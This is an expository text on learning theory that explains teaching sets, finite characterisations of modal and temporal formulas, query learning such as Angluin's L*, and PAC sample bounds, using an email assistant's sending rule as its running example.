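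At the other extreme, specifying "never send" again takes all 1,024 messages as labelled examples, because for each message there is a threshold rule that permits only that message. A threshold rule that depends on all ten features takes at most 462 examples. Lee and colleagues, citing the 1995 paper, report that the average number of examples over all threshold rules grows no faster than *n*².

The teacher's task is harder when a rule combines two scores. For example, an assistant might be allowed to send a message only if the message passes two weighted tests, one for risk and one for usefulness. Servedio proved that for rules of this kind, even computing how many examples the best teacher needs is NP-hard. The problem can therefore be hard even when every rule has a short, natural description.

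### Which connectives keep teaching sets small

The classes so far limit the shape of a rule. Other classes limit only which connectives a rule can use, such as "and" or "not", and allow any nesting. Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues (2026) survey the results for every possible choice of connectives, including a classification they trace to Dalmau's 1999 work. In the three cases where the only connective is AND, OR or exclusive-or, *n* + 1 examples are enough for every formula on *n* features. Each of these classes may also include "always" and "never".

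With exclusive-or, the developer shows one message with no features and then, for each feature, one message with only that feature. If adding a feature to the empty message changes the label, the formula contains that feature. With AND, the developer constructs the examples as for monotone checklists, and "never" needs one example, as above.

For every other choice of connectives, the number of examples can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features and the size of the formula. The hard cases include AND together with OR, and a single connective that returns the majority of three inputs. AND and NOT together can express every possible rule, so each rule takes all 2^*n* examples. Checklists avoid this because they apply "not" only to single features, never to a group of conditions.

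These results assume that the learner knows the full list of features. Bezhanishvili and colleagues also consider formulas that can draw on an unlimited supply of features, including ones the developer never thought of. Formulas that use only AND or only OR still need only about as many examples as they have parts. For AND, the yes example can lack every feature the formula doesn't mention, so the learner can't add one as a condition. Every formula that combines AND and OR still has a finite teaching set, though sometimes a very large one.

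When the number of features is unlimited, a finite set of examples can no longer specify an exclusive-or rule. In any such set, two features must match each other in every example. Adding both to the formula changes the rule but none of the labels in the set, because the two cancel out there. The survey also covers formulas about possibility and necessity, which the next section discusses.

The table lists how many examples the main classes of rules need. Here *r* is the number of conditions in the target, *ℓ* is the total number of conditions across all terms, and *n* is the number of features.

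| Rule class | Examples needed | With ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone checklists | min(*r* + 1, *n*) | 4 for the email rule, at most 10 |
| Checklists | min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) | 5 for the email rule, at most 11 |
| Checklists and "never" | 2^*n* for "never", otherwise unchanged | 1,024 for "never" |
| Monotone DNF, learner knows the number of terms *k* | at most *ℓ* + *k* | at most 12 for two terms of five conditions |
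| Monotone DNF, learner allows up to *s* terms | at most *n*^*s* + *s* | at least 25 for the same rule if *s* = 3 |
| DNF with each feature used at most once, *k* known | hardest rule: *n* to *n* + 2*k* | 10 to 14 for *k* = 2 |
| Monotone decision lists | hardest rule: *n* to 2*n* − 1 | 10 to 19 |
| Boxes with *d* numerical features | hardest rule: 2 + 2*d* | 22 for *d* = 10 |
| Any rule on at most *k* features | about 2^*k* on average | 8 for the email rule if *k* = 3 |
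| Threshold rules | *n* + 1 to 2^*n*, depending on the rule | 512 for the email rule |
| Monotone formulas of moderate size | hardest rule: exponential in *n* | at least 32 for "one of five pairs" |
| Formulas with only AND, only OR or only exclusive-or | at most *n* + 1 | at most 11 |
| All rules | 2^*n* | 1,024 |

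## Rules about relations, time and possibility

So far, each situation has been described by a fixed list of features. There were finitely many situations, so a developer could always specify the target by showing all of them. Many rules instead concern how things are connected, such as who reports to whom, which event follows which, or what could happen next. A situation is then a structure of any size, so there are infinitely many situations and rules. A developer can't show every situation, and some rules have no finite teaching set.

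An example is a finite structure labelled yes or no. The structure may be a small database of facts, such as "Ana reports to Ben" and "Ben is a manager", together with the person the rule is about. It may also be a graph, in which arrows connect points and each point has features, or a timeline, which is a sequence of moments with the events at each. Logicians write the rules as formulas and count two formulas as the same rule if they agree on every structure. They call a finite teaching set for a formula a finite characterisation.

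### Possibly and necessarily on a graph

Modal logic is the logic of possibility and necessity. Suppose the points of a graph are states of an outgoing message, and each arrow leads to a state that could come next. "Possibly approved" holds at a point if at least one arrow from it leads to an approved state. "Necessarily approved" holds if every arrow from it does. At a dead end, a point with no outgoing arrows, every "possibly ..." formula is false and every "necessarily ..." formula is true. The full modal language builds formulas from features and the constants "always" and "never", using AND, OR, NOT and the two modal operators in any combination.

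Ten Cate and Koudijs (2023) proved in *Characterising Modal Formulas with Examples* that no formula of this language has a finite characterisation against the rest of it. Their proof uses the fact that, for every number *n*, some formula means "the longest path from here has exactly *n* steps". In a finite graph, a path that visits a point twice can loop forever, so the longest path, if there is one, has fewer steps than the graph has points. If *n* is larger than the number of points in any of the examples, no example has a longest path of exactly *n* steps.

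Take any target and any finite set of correctly labelled examples. There are two cases.

- Some targets permit only graphs whose paths stay below a fixed length. The rival is then "the target, or the longest path has exactly *n* steps", with *n* above that length too. The added part is false on every example, so the rival fits them all. But it also permits a plain chain of *n* steps, which the target forbids.
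- Other targets permit graphs with arbitrarily long paths. The rival is then "the target, and the longest path does not have exactly *n* steps", which again fits every example. To find a graph where the two differ, take one that the target permits and that has a path of at least *n* steps, unfold it into a tree, and cut off everything beyond *n* steps. If *n* is also larger than the number of nested operators in the target, the cut doesn't change the target's label. The target permits the resulting graph and the rival forbids it.

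If a developer teaches the rule "there is no next state" with graphs of at most 40 points, the rule "there is no next state, or the longest path has exactly 50 steps" will also fit every example.

Limiting the graphs instead of the formulas rarely helps. Ten Cate and Koudijs show that within a given class of graphs, every formula has a finite characterisation only if any finite list of features yields finitely many different rules. The proof uses the examples that characterise "never", the formula that is false everywhere. These examples are all labelled no, so any formula that is true somewhere must be true on at least one of them, or it would fit them all. Two different rules therefore can't agree on every example, because their exclusive-or would be true somewhere but false on all the examples. If "never" has *m* examples, there can be at most 2^*m* rules.

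### Modal formulas that finitely many graphs can specify

Restricting the language works better. If formulas may use only AND, OR, "possibly" and a fixed list of features, two example graphs specify the rule "some next state is both approved and logged".

The first graph, labelled yes, has a starting point without features and one arrow to a state whose only features are approved and logged. Every graph that satisfies the target contains a copy of this one, possibly with more features and arrows. Adding features or arrows never makes a true formula of this language false, so every formula that is true on the first graph follows from the target.

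The second graph, labelled no, comes as close to the target as it can without satisfying it. Its starting point has every feature. One arrow leads to a state with every feature except "approved", and another leads to a state with every feature except "logged". Both lead to a final state that has every feature and an arrow to itself. Every formula that is false on this graph implies the target. A formula that fits both examples therefore follows from the target and also implies it, so it is the same rule.

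Ten Cate and Koudijs extended this idea to formulas with AND, OR and both operators, but without NOT or the two constants. For each such formula, they construct a finite set of "yes" graphs that any permitted graph must match or exceed, and a finite set of "no" graphs that no forbidden graph can exceed. Comparing graphs is harder here than in the example, because an extra arrow can make "necessarily approved" false.

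Adding the constants brings the problem back. If a language has both operators together with AND and "never", a formula can again require the longest path to have exactly *n* steps, meaning that some path reaches a dead end after *n* steps and no path goes further. "Never" then has no finite characterisation. A language with only one of the two operators can include both constants without this problem.

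The survey by Bezhanishvili and colleagues classifies every language that consists of some set of connectives and at least one of the two operators. All formulas have finite characterisations if the language stays within one of these limits:

- AND, OR and the constants, with only one of the operators
- AND and OR, with both operators
- NOT and the constants, with both operators
- OR and "never", with both operators

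The list should also include the language with AND, "always", "possibly" and "necessarily", which the survey omits. Ten Cate and Koudijs point out that finite characterisations survive when AND is swapped with OR, "possibly" with "necessarily", and "always" with "never". Making these swaps in the last language on the list produces the missing one. In any other language, some formulas have no finite characterisation. The classification also determines in which languages a learner can identify the target by asking for labels, which the next section covers.

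A finite characterisation may still be far too large to use. In an earlier abstract with the same title, ten Cate and Koudijs (2022) report that a teacher can construct a characterisation in polynomial time for formulas with only AND and "possibly". For the language with AND, OR and both modal operators, their construction is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^*n*)), bounds its growth. They did not prove that such large sets are necessary. Bezhanishvili and colleagues leave open which of these languages have characterisations of polynomial size.

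### Patterns in a database

Formulas with AND and "possibly" also describe patterns in a database, where the arrows stand for a relation between people or things. "Reports to someone who is both a manager and on duty" has the same form as "some next state is both approved and logged". Description logics, which are languages for defining concepts in knowledge bases, use such formulas with several named relations. Conjunctive queries, which check whether a given pattern of facts occurs, are more general because the pattern may contain cycles, as in "reviews the work of someone who reviews theirs".

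To teach such a pattern, a developer can turn it into the yes example by giving each unnamed person a name. In the yes example for the reporting rule, Ana reports to Ben, who is a manager and on duty. Every pattern that fits this example is either the target or weaker than it. The no examples come from a frontier, a set of weaker patterns from which all other weaker patterns follow. If patterns can trace the relation only from a person to their superior, the frontier for the reporting rule contains one pattern, in which Ana reports to two people, one a manager and the other on duty. Showing this pattern as a database labelled no completes the characterisation.

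Balder ten Cate and Victor Dalmau worked out in 2021 when such a method is efficient for conjunctive queries. According to *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022), polynomial-size characterisations against all conjunctive queries exist only for patterns whose cycles, if any, all pass through the person the query is about. The mutual review above is such a cycle. "Knows someone who belongs to a ring of three people, each reviewing the next" doesn't qualify, because the ring doesn't include that person.

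### After a warning, a confirmation

Fortin and colleagues study rules about timelines. Each rule holds or fails at moment 0 and combines events with AND and operators such as "at the next moment" and "at some later moment". The paper begins with path queries, which describe a single sequence of steps, such as "at some later moment there is a warning, and at a still later moment a confirmation". The language cannot express "every warning is followed by a confirmation", because that rule needs "every" and "if".

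If the learner considers only path queries with "next" and "later", three timelines specify the first rule.

| Timeline | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | warning | confirmation | – | – | yes |
| 2 | – | – | warning | – | confirmation | yes |
| 3 | – | – | confirmation | warning | – | no |

Timeline 1 rules out any rule that requires other events or a longer wait. Timeline 2 rules out those that fix the timing, such as "a warning at the next moment". Five rules fit both:

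- the target
- "a warning later"
- "a confirmation later"
- "a confirmation at moment 2 or later"
- "always"

All except the target are true on timeline 3, so its label removes them.

The order of events in timeline 3 matters. If it were replaced with a more obvious no example, a warning that nobody ever confirms, both rules that mention only a confirmation would be false on it. Those rules would still fit the labels, and the learner could conclude that no warning is needed. At least three timelines are always needed. Without a no example, "always" fits. With only one yes example, a rule that specifies the exact moment of both events fits it. That rule is stricter than the target, so no correctly labelled no example can exclude it.

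Fortin and colleagues proved that every path query with "next" and "later" has a characterisation of polynomial size. This result no longer holds if "later" can also mean "now or later". Suppose the target is "now or later, a warning and a confirmation occur at the same moment", and the rival is "now or later a warning, then at the same moment or later a confirmation, then at the same moment or later a warning", and so on for a thousand steps. A single moment with both events satisfies all thousand steps, but if the events never coincide, the steps require a thousand separate moments. The two rules therefore give the same label on any shorter timeline. A developer can always make the rival longer than the longest example, so no finite set of examples rules out every such rival.

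With only "next" and the strict "later", four timelines specify the corresponding rule, that the two events happen together at some later moment. In one yes example both events happen at moment 1, and in the other both happen at moment 2. The two no examples each have just one of the events, at moment 1. With "now or later", a finite set of examples can still specify the rule if the learner knows a limit on the rule's length, because a single no example that alternates warnings and confirmations for long enough then excludes all the rivals.

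Fortin and colleagues showed that a path query with "next" and "now or later" has a finite characterisation exactly when its simplified form does not require two events together at an isolated moment. A moment is isolated if it comes after the first and no "next" links it to its neighbours. Every query with a finite characterisation has one of polynomial size. The warning rule has such a characterisation because each of its moments involves only one event. In this larger language it needs additional timelines, including one labelled "no" where both events happen at the same moment.

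With the operator "until", examples can fail to separate a rule from a rival that mentions an event missing from all of them. "A until B" holds if B happens at some later moment and A happens at every moment in between. Suppose the target is "a confirmation at the next moment", and the learner allows events that the developer never thought of. A rival is "X until a confirmation", where X is one of those events and appears in no example. In the examples, the rival holds only when a confirmation comes at the next moment, so it agrees with the target on all of them. If the list of events is fixed, every path query with "until" has a characterisation of at most exponential size. Fortin and colleagues reduce this to polynomial size for rules where, at each step, neither the set of events required while waiting nor the set that ends the wait contains the other. It is not known whether polynomial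 size is enough for the remaining rules.

### Several sequences at once

Rules that join several sequences with AND still have finite characterisations if they use only "next" and "later", but these characterisations can be very large. Fortin and colleagues construct a rule that requires ten sequences built from ten events. Each sequence leaves out a different event and cycles through the other nine ten times, always in the same order. Each sequence therefore has 90 steps, and the whole rule has 900.

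For each possible order of the ten events, one rival adds to the target the requirement that the events happen in that order, possibly with others in between. These rivals are stricter than the target, so only yes examples can exclude them. But any timeline that satisfies the target and lacks one of the orders contains all the others. Each yes example therefore excludes at most one of these rivals, so the developer needs at least 10! = 3,628,800 yes examples.

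Here too, limiting the rival rules reduces the number of timelines needed. If the learner considers only rules whose sequences all have the same length, polynomially many timelines are enough to specify rules with one event per step, including this one. This restriction excludes the rivals because the order they add takes only ten steps.

### Background knowledge

A learner may also know facts that connect the events. In *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology*, Jung, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) add such knowledge as an ontology, a set of statements that hold at every moment. They also replace single events with database patterns, so a rule can match someone who reports to a manager now and to a director later.

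Background knowledge, in the form of an ontology, can make a rule harder to specify. Without an ontology, three timelines specify the rule "the order is complete at some later moment" in a language that includes "now or later": the order is complete at moment 1 (yes), at moment 2 (yes), or only at moment 0 (no). Suppose an ontology then states that an order is complete exactly when it is both paid and delivered. The rule now requires two events at the same moment, and any finite set of examples also fits some rival rule that alternates between "paid" and "delivered". Without the ontology, the yes examples excluded these rivals because those examples recorded no payment or delivery. The ontology makes every complete order count as paid and delivered, so the rivals are true in those examples too.

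Jung and colleagues proved that this kind of hidden combination is the only new obstacle for path queries with "next" and "now or later", if the database patterns have finite characterisations under the ontology and the ontology meets a technical condition. The size of a characterisation depends on what the ontology can express. For tree-shaped patterns, characterisations are polynomial under two simple ontology languages from the DL-Lite family, which mainly state that one class or relation is part of another, but the known ones are exponential under ALCHI, which allows NOT and nested conditions.

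A rule that the ontology makes impossible to satisfy has no finite characterisation in such a language. The rule amounts to a complete ban, so every example timeline is labelled "no", and those labels also fit a rule that needs more moments than the longest example has. With the checklists of the previous section, a finite set of examples could teach "never send", though it took all 1,024 messages.

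### What the restricted languages leave out

Most of the languages with finite characterisations either leave out NOT or allow it only without AND and OR. The table shows what some of these languages gain from the restriction and, for each, a rule it cannot express.

| Language | Which formulas have a finite characterisation | Size | A rule it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full modal language | none | – | – |
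| AND and "possibly" | all | polynomial | "every next state is approved" |
| AND, OR, "possibly" and "necessarily" | all | known construction is non-elementary | "there is no next state" |
| Conjunctive queries | those without cycles, apart from cycles through the person in question | polynomial | "reports to nobody" |
| Path queries with "next" and "later" | all | polynomial | "every warning is followed by a confirmation" |
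| Several such sequences joined by AND | all | can grow factorially | "no warning ever occurs" |

Developers often most want to specify prohibitions and rules about every case. Some of these fit a restricted language if the learner's features are defined differently. In the previous section, replacing "attachment" with "no attachment" turned the email rule into a monotone checklist. Similarly, if "no warning" is a feature, the rule "every next state either has no warning or can lead to a confirmation" needs only OR, "possibly" and "necessarily". Ten Cate and Koudijs note in their abstract that their result for this language extends to formulas in which some features appear only with NOT and the others only without it. The rule then has a finite characterisation, but only if the learner knows in advance that warnings can count only against a state and confirmations only in its favour.

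## When the learner asks the questions

A developer who doesn't know which examples will help can let the learner ask about single situations (membership queries) or about a whole rule (equivalence queries). The goal is still to identify the rule exactly. Unlike a teacher, the learner has to use some of its questions to find out which situations are informative.

To identify the hardest rule to teach in a class, a learner that uses only membership queries needs at least as many examples as a good teacher would, as Goldman and Kearns showed with a short proof. Suppose the learner names a rule while a second rule in the class also fits every answer. If the second rule had been the target, the learner would have asked the same questions, heard the same answers and wrongly named the first rule. A learner that always succeeds therefore stops only when one rule is left. Its questions and their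 answers then form a teaching set for that rule, so for the hardest rule to teach, it must ask at least as many questions as the teaching dimension.

### Finding the first permitted message

Checklists on ten features have a teaching dimension of 11, but a learner that starts without any example may need 1,023 membership queries. Of the 59,049 checklists, 1,024 fix all ten features, so each permits only one message. Angluin imagines an opponent who answers no to every query. Each no removes only one of these 1,024 checklists, so two are still possible after 1,022 queries and the learner needs one more.

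Starting with one permitted message removes the difficulty. The learner reverses one feature at a time and asks about each of the ten resulting messages. The rule requires the feature's original value if the answer is no, and ignores the feature if the answer is yes. Ten queries always identify the rule, and no method can guarantee fewer, because 1,024 checklists fit the first message and each answer can at best halve their number. Including the first message, the learner needs 11 examples for the email rule. A teacher needs five, because the teacher knows which seven features are irrelevant and can reverse them all in one message.

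A learner needs many questions to get its first yes only when the target rule permits a very small share of messages. The email rule permits one message in eight, so a learner that asks about random messages gets a yes after about eight tries. If the rule is a monotone checklist, the learner doesn't need to search, because every such checklist permits the message with all ten features.

Equivalence queries can also end the search, but only if the learner may propose the right rule. If "never send" belongs to the class, the learner can propose it first. A yes rules out every exception at once. Otherwise the reply is a message that the target permits, and ten membership queries then identify the target. If the class leaves out "never send" and the learner may propose only rules from the class, every checklist it proposes permits some message. The opponent can reply that the target forbids that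 message, which again removes at most one of the 1,024 checklists. Adding "never send" to the class raises the teaching dimension from 11 to 1,024 but cuts the number of queries from 1,023 to 11.

Angluin uses the same advantage to learn monotone rules with several alternatives, such as "known recipient and approved, or reply and office hours". The learner first proposes "never send" and receives a permitted message. It removes features from this message one at a time, asking after each removal whether the message is still permitted and restoring the feature if it isn't. The remaining features form one complete alternative, or term, such as "known recipient and approved". The learner adds this term to its proposal and asks again. A rule with *k* terms on *n* features takes at most *k* + 1 equivalence queries and *kn* membership queries. For the rule with five terms of six conditions on 30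 features, that is six equivalence queries and 150 membership queries. A teacher limited to labelled examples needs at least 7,776 of them if the learner allows a sixth term.

### Learning a finite automaton

A finite automaton reads a sequence of events, moves between a fixed number of states, and labels the sequence according to the state it ends in. In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns any such automaton from both kinds of query. Suppose the assistant has a button that pauses it on the first press and resumes it on the next. The assistant may send when it is not paused, so the target labels a sequence yes if it contains an even number of presses. The only other event, an incoming email, changes nothing. The learner knows the two events but not what they do or how many states there are.

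1. The learner asks about the empty sequence (yes), "press" (no) and "email" (yes).
2. "Email" has the same label as the empty sequence, so the learner assumes for now that both lead to the same state. "Press" has a different label, so it must lead to a second state.
3. The learner asks what can follow a press: "press, press" (yes) and "press, email" (no). Both labels match a state it already has.
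4. Each event now has a known effect in each state. The learner proposes the automaton in which a press switches between the states and an email leaves the state unchanged. The answer is that it is right.

This takes five membership queries and one equivalence query. It is straightforward because no two states share a label. Now suppose resuming takes two presses, the second to confirm. The assistant is paused after one press and after two, but a further press resumes it only in the second case. After its first five questions, the learner proposes that a single press pauses the assistant for good. It receives the counterexample "press, press, press", labelled yes.

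The learner adds this sequence and its beginnings to its table. It then sees that one press and two presses have the same label, but that adding another press to each gives different labels. From then on it records two labels for each sequence, one for the sequence itself and one for the sequence followed by a press. These pairs of labels separate the three states, and the learner's second proposal is right. The whole run takes 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

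After each wrong proposal, the learner distinguishes at least one more state, and it never distinguishes more than the *n* states of the smallest automaton for the target. It therefore needs at most *n* equivalence queries. If there are *k* events and no counterexample is longer than *m*, the table has at most (*k* + 1)(*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) rows and *n* columns, and each entry takes at most one membership query to fill. The three-state example therefore needs at most 81 membership queries.

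L* needs to be told whether each guess is right, and to be given a counterexample when it is wrong. Suppose the target rule permits only one sequence of ten events, each of two kinds, like a password. The rule's automaton has only 12 states, but Angluin proved that a learner that gets no counterexamples for its wrong guesses needs 1,023 queries in the worst case.

### Extended teaching dimension

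The teaching dimension underestimates the number of membership queries because it considers only labellings that some rule in the class produces. While a learner searches for its first permitted message, the answers look like "never send", even if that rule is not in the class. In 1995 Tibor Hegedüs introduced the extended teaching dimension (XTD), which covers every possible labelling *f* of the situations:

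XTD(*C*) = max over all labellings *f* of ( min |*S*| over all sets *S* of situations on which at most one rule in *C* agrees with *f* )

For the checklists, the labelling "never" needs 1,023 messages, because any two unlabelled messages leave two checklists that permit only one message each. XTD is therefore 1,023. For the rules about file sizes from the first section it is 2. The number of membership queries that the best learner needs in the worst case, MQ, satisfies

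max(XTD(*C*), log₂|*C*|) ≤ MQ(*C*) ≤ XTD(*C*) · log₂|*C*|.

The left side includes the logarithm because one answer can at best halve the number of rules. It includes XTD because an opponent can answer according to the hardest labelling as long as some rule in the class fits, which leaves at least two rules consistent with the answers until the learner has asked XTD questions.

For the upper bound, the learner labels each situation as most of the remaining rules do. By the definition of XTD, it can choose at most XTD situations so that no more than one rule agrees with this majority labelling on all of them. The learner asks about those situations. If all the answers match the majority labelling, one rule is left. If an answer doesn't match, it removes at least half of the remaining rules, and the learner starts again with the rest.

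For the 11 file-size rules, the bounds put the number of queries between four and six, and repeated halving takes four. For the checklists, the upper bound is over 16,000 queries, which is useless because there are only 1,024 messages to ask about.

In 1996, Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues worked out the corresponding condition for learners that can make both kinds of query. Roughly, a polynomial number of queries is enough when every labelling outside the class has a small set of examples that no rule in the class fits. If the class contains "never send", three messages are always enough to show that a rule is not a checklist. Two are permitted, and the third is forbidden although each of its feature values occurs in one of the other two. If the class leaves out "never send", it takes all 1,024 messages to show that no checklist fits that labelling. Angluin's *Queries Revisited* (2001) discusses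 eight measures of this kind, including the teaching dimension and the VC dimension.

### Asking only about real cases

Membership queries let the learner invent situations, which can be impractical. Angluin gives the example of a system that learns to recognise tumours on X-rays. To ask about a combination of features, it would have to produce a realistic artificial X-ray with those features. In active learning, the learner instead chooses from a large pool of real, unlabelled cases and asks for as few labels as possible. It usually aims for a low error rate rather than the exact target.

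Steve Hanneke adapted the extended teaching dimension to this setting in 2007 by applying it to a finite pool and treating rules that label the whole pool the same way as one rule. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Hanneke and Yang proved that the worst-case value of this measure, and of almost every other measure in the field, equals a single quantity, which they call the star number. The star number is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a central rule and, for each situation, another rule that differs from the central one on that situation and on none of the others.

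The star number of the file-size rules is 2. For the checklists it is 1,023, where the rule at the centre of the star is a checklist that permits only one message. For rules that permit sending between two times of day, it is infinite if the permitted period can be arbitrarily short. Hanneke and Yang credit Sanjoy Dasgupta with discovering that choosing which cases to label hardly helps with such intervals in the worst case. The learner has to find a time inside the permitted period before it can locate the period's ends. But halving saves many labels when the rule has a single cut-off.

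Wrong labels narrow the differences between classes in how many labels they need. Hanneke and Yang found that when labels are very unreliable, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number. Their method repeats questions to average out the errors, and estimates how much the answers vary so that it doesn't waste labels on cases where the answer is nearly random.

### Finite characterisations and membership queries

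Membership queries can also identify formulas like those of the previous section. If an algorithm can compute a finite characterisation of every formula in a language, the learner can go through the formulas from shortest to longest and ask about the structures in each characterisation. If all the answers match the characterisation's labels, that formula is the target, because no other formula fits them. Otherwise the learner moves on to the next formula. The target is somewhere in the list, so the learner reaches it after finitely many questions.

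Conversely, we can use a learner that always succeeds to compute a characterisation of any formula. We run the learner and answer its questions according to that formula. The answers characterise the formula because, by Goldman and Kearns's argument, no other formula fits them all. The survey by Bezhanishvili and colleagues can therefore treat learning and characterisation together when it classifies modal languages.

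The learner can still be slow. Two graphs are enough to specify "some next state is both approved and logged", but a learner that works through the list may first have to try every shorter formula. With 50 features, there are about 10¹⁵ rules of the form "some next state has all of these features". A learner that knows the target has this form can find it in 50 queries by starting with a next state that has all 50 features and removing them one at a time.

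A learner can use equivalence queries to identify any formula even in the full modal language, where no formula has a finite characterisation. It proposes one formula after another until it is told that one is right. This may take extremely long, but it ends, because the final yes confirms the formula on infinitely many graphs, which no finite set of examples could do.

### Who can answer an equivalence query

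Whoever answers equivalence queries must be able to find an error in any wrong rule. Angluin considers this too much to expect of a human expert and suggests random testing instead, which replaces exact identification with PAC learning. The learner checks each proposed rule against random labelled situations and treats the first mismatch as the counterexample. For 95% confidence that the final rule has an error rate of at most 1%, it is enough to test the first proposal on 369 situations and each later one on about 70 more than the one before.

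Formal verification keeps learning exact by using a program, called a verifier, that either proves a proposal meets a formal specification in every situation or finds a situation where it doesn't. But someone has to write that specification first, and a developer who turned to examples because the rule was hard to write down doesn't have one. Complete checks can also take too long, so many tools search only small cases. Jha and Seshia (2015) examine the effects of such limits in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. One of their checkers reports an error only if it is smaller than some permitted case the checker has already seen. If the target rule permits files of up to 4 megabytes and the learner proposes a limit of 8, every error is larger than every permitted file, so this checker never reports one.

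In adversarial search, people or programs deliberately look for cases where the proposed rule fails. They can find errors that random tests would almost never reveal, and they need no formal specification as long as they can recognise a wrong answer. But the learner never gets confirmation that the rule is right, because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak.

### Writing programs from counterexamples

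Program synthesis uses these substitutes. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program is wrong. The learner adds this input to its examples and tries again. The class of possible programs often comes from a sketch, a partly written program with gaps for the learner to fill.

Jha and Seshia present the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of rounds for finite classes, because the examples the learner collects must form a teaching set. This argument works for one of the methods they describe, which researchers have used to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. In this method, the learner asks whether a second program also fits the examples. If one does, the learner receives an input on which the two programs differ and asks for the correct output.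 The loop ends when no second program fits the examples, which means they form a teaching set.

The argument fails if the verifier can confirm that a program is correct. The class of programs with at most one exception has a teaching dimension of 1,024, but the learner can propose "permit everything" and either be told that it is right or receive the exception, so it needs at most one counterexample. The teaching dimension is a lower bound only if the learner must reach certainty from the examples alone. It is not an upper bound whether or not the verifier can confirm a correct program, because the verifier may keep returning inputs that each rule out just one program.

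Jha and Seshia also compared verifiers that return any error with verifiers that always return the smallest one. Small counterexamples are easier for people to understand, but they don't enlarge the set of classes a learner can eventually learn. They may or may not reduce the number of rounds.

### Is exact learning necessary for general intelligence?

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Google DeepMind researchers, argues that developers should aim for exact learning, at least for deduction, which means deriving conclusions from given facts and rules. Examples include applying tax law and calculating an insurance payout. Every well-formed question of this kind has a correct answer, and a single wrong step can spoil the conclusion. Training on a sample promises good results only on average, for questions from a similar source. But the developer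 of a general-purpose system doesn't know which questions people will ask, so the system has to do well whatever source they come from. Since a source could consist of one question asked repeatedly, the system has to be right on every question.

György and colleagues base their mathematical case on rules that rarely disagree. Suppose one rule lets the assistant pay a bill if the balance is at least the amount due, and another only if the balance is more than the amount due. The two disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random 32-bit numbers happens about once in 4.3 billion cases. György and colleagues proved that with fewer than half that many random examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules. Both are simple threshold rules that answer yes about half the time. A teacher could show the learner which rule is correct with one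 example in which the numbers are equal.

A learner could avoid this problem by favouring "at least" from the start, but not if it treats all input positions alike and both labels alike. Swapping the two numbers and swapping yes and no turns "at least" into "more than", so such a learner can't favour either rule. György and colleagues show that this applies to standard fully connected networks trained by gradient descent, if their last layer starts from suitably symmetric random weights.

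Choosing examples for a particular learner can greatly reduce the number needed. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues proved that for any threshold rule on *d* features, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples is enough for this classifier to learn the rule. With ten features, that is at most 22 examples, compared with the 512 needed to specify the email rule to every consistent learner of threshold rules. György and colleagues expect the same small set to work very poorly with a neural network.

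They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on logic puzzles with the reasoning steps written out. Its accuracy was 1.0 on puzzles from the same generator and 0.999 on puzzles from a different one, so the result was still not exact. Without the written steps, it did much worse on both.

They discuss the objection that current methods keep improving. The failures they cite come from models up to early 2025, and they grant that newer models often correct such mistakes. Adding training data wherever a system fails might eventually produce a teaching set. They answer that as systems gain more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to eliminate catastrophic mistakes, but it doesn't establish that every answer must be right, because a system without catastrophic mistakes could still get harmless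 questions wrong.

Another objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether learning has succeeded. Confirming that a network compares two 32-bit numbers correctly could take 2⁶⁴ tests, about 2 × 10¹⁹. György and colleagues reply that exactness is a useful goal for designing learning methods even when nobody can verify the result. That may be true for researchers, but it doesn't help a developer who must decide whether to rely on a particular system.

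A developer could also leave the deduction to a conventional program that makes no logical errors and use learning only to guide its search. A poor guess slows the search but doesn't produce a wrong answer. György and colleagues accept this for games and formal mathematics. For questions in ordinary language, a learned component still has to translate the question into formal terms, and if it mistranslates, the program correctly solves the wrong problem. One translator they cite was right 76% of the time on problems like those it was trained on and 46% on others.

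The argument applies only to tasks whose rules determine the correct answer to every question. György and colleagues acknowledge that correctness on all inputs is impossible where only data define the answer, as in image recognition. A developer's sense of which emails are improper may be more like image recognition than tax law.

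## Random examples and approximately correct rules

An assistant that learns from its user's outgoing mail gets whatever messages the user happens to write. Five such messages are very unlikely to single out the email rule, so PAC learning has a weaker requirement than exact identification. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule must have an error of at most ε, for every target rule in the class and every distribution of situations.

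*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. If the urn contains ten kinds in unknown proportions, then by Valiant's bound about 2,900 random draws are enough to find, with 99% confidence, kinds that together make up at least 99% of the marbles. The sample may still miss several kinds if they are rare enough.

### Why 1,560 random messages are enough

Suppose a checklist has an error above ε. It fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |C| such checklists, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |C| · e^(−ε*m*). This is no more than δ if

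*m* ≥ (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, gives this short proof. For the 59,049 checklists, the bound is 1,560 random examples when ε and δ are both 0.01, whereas five chosen examples specify the email rule exactly.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra examples because δ appears only in a logarithm. Reducing the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound from 1,560 to 2,481. Greater accuracy requires more, since making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many examples. Adding irrelevant features, so that there are a thousand features instead of ten, raises the bound to about 110,000, while the number of chosen examples stays at five.

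The bound covers the worst possible source of messages, so a particular source may require far fewer examples. If all 1,024 messages were equally common, 113 random ones would, with 99% probability, eliminate every candidate except the email rule. One message in eight would satisfy the rule and, for each condition, one in eight would fail that condition alone. These informative examples would therefore turn up soon, though they may be rare in real mail.

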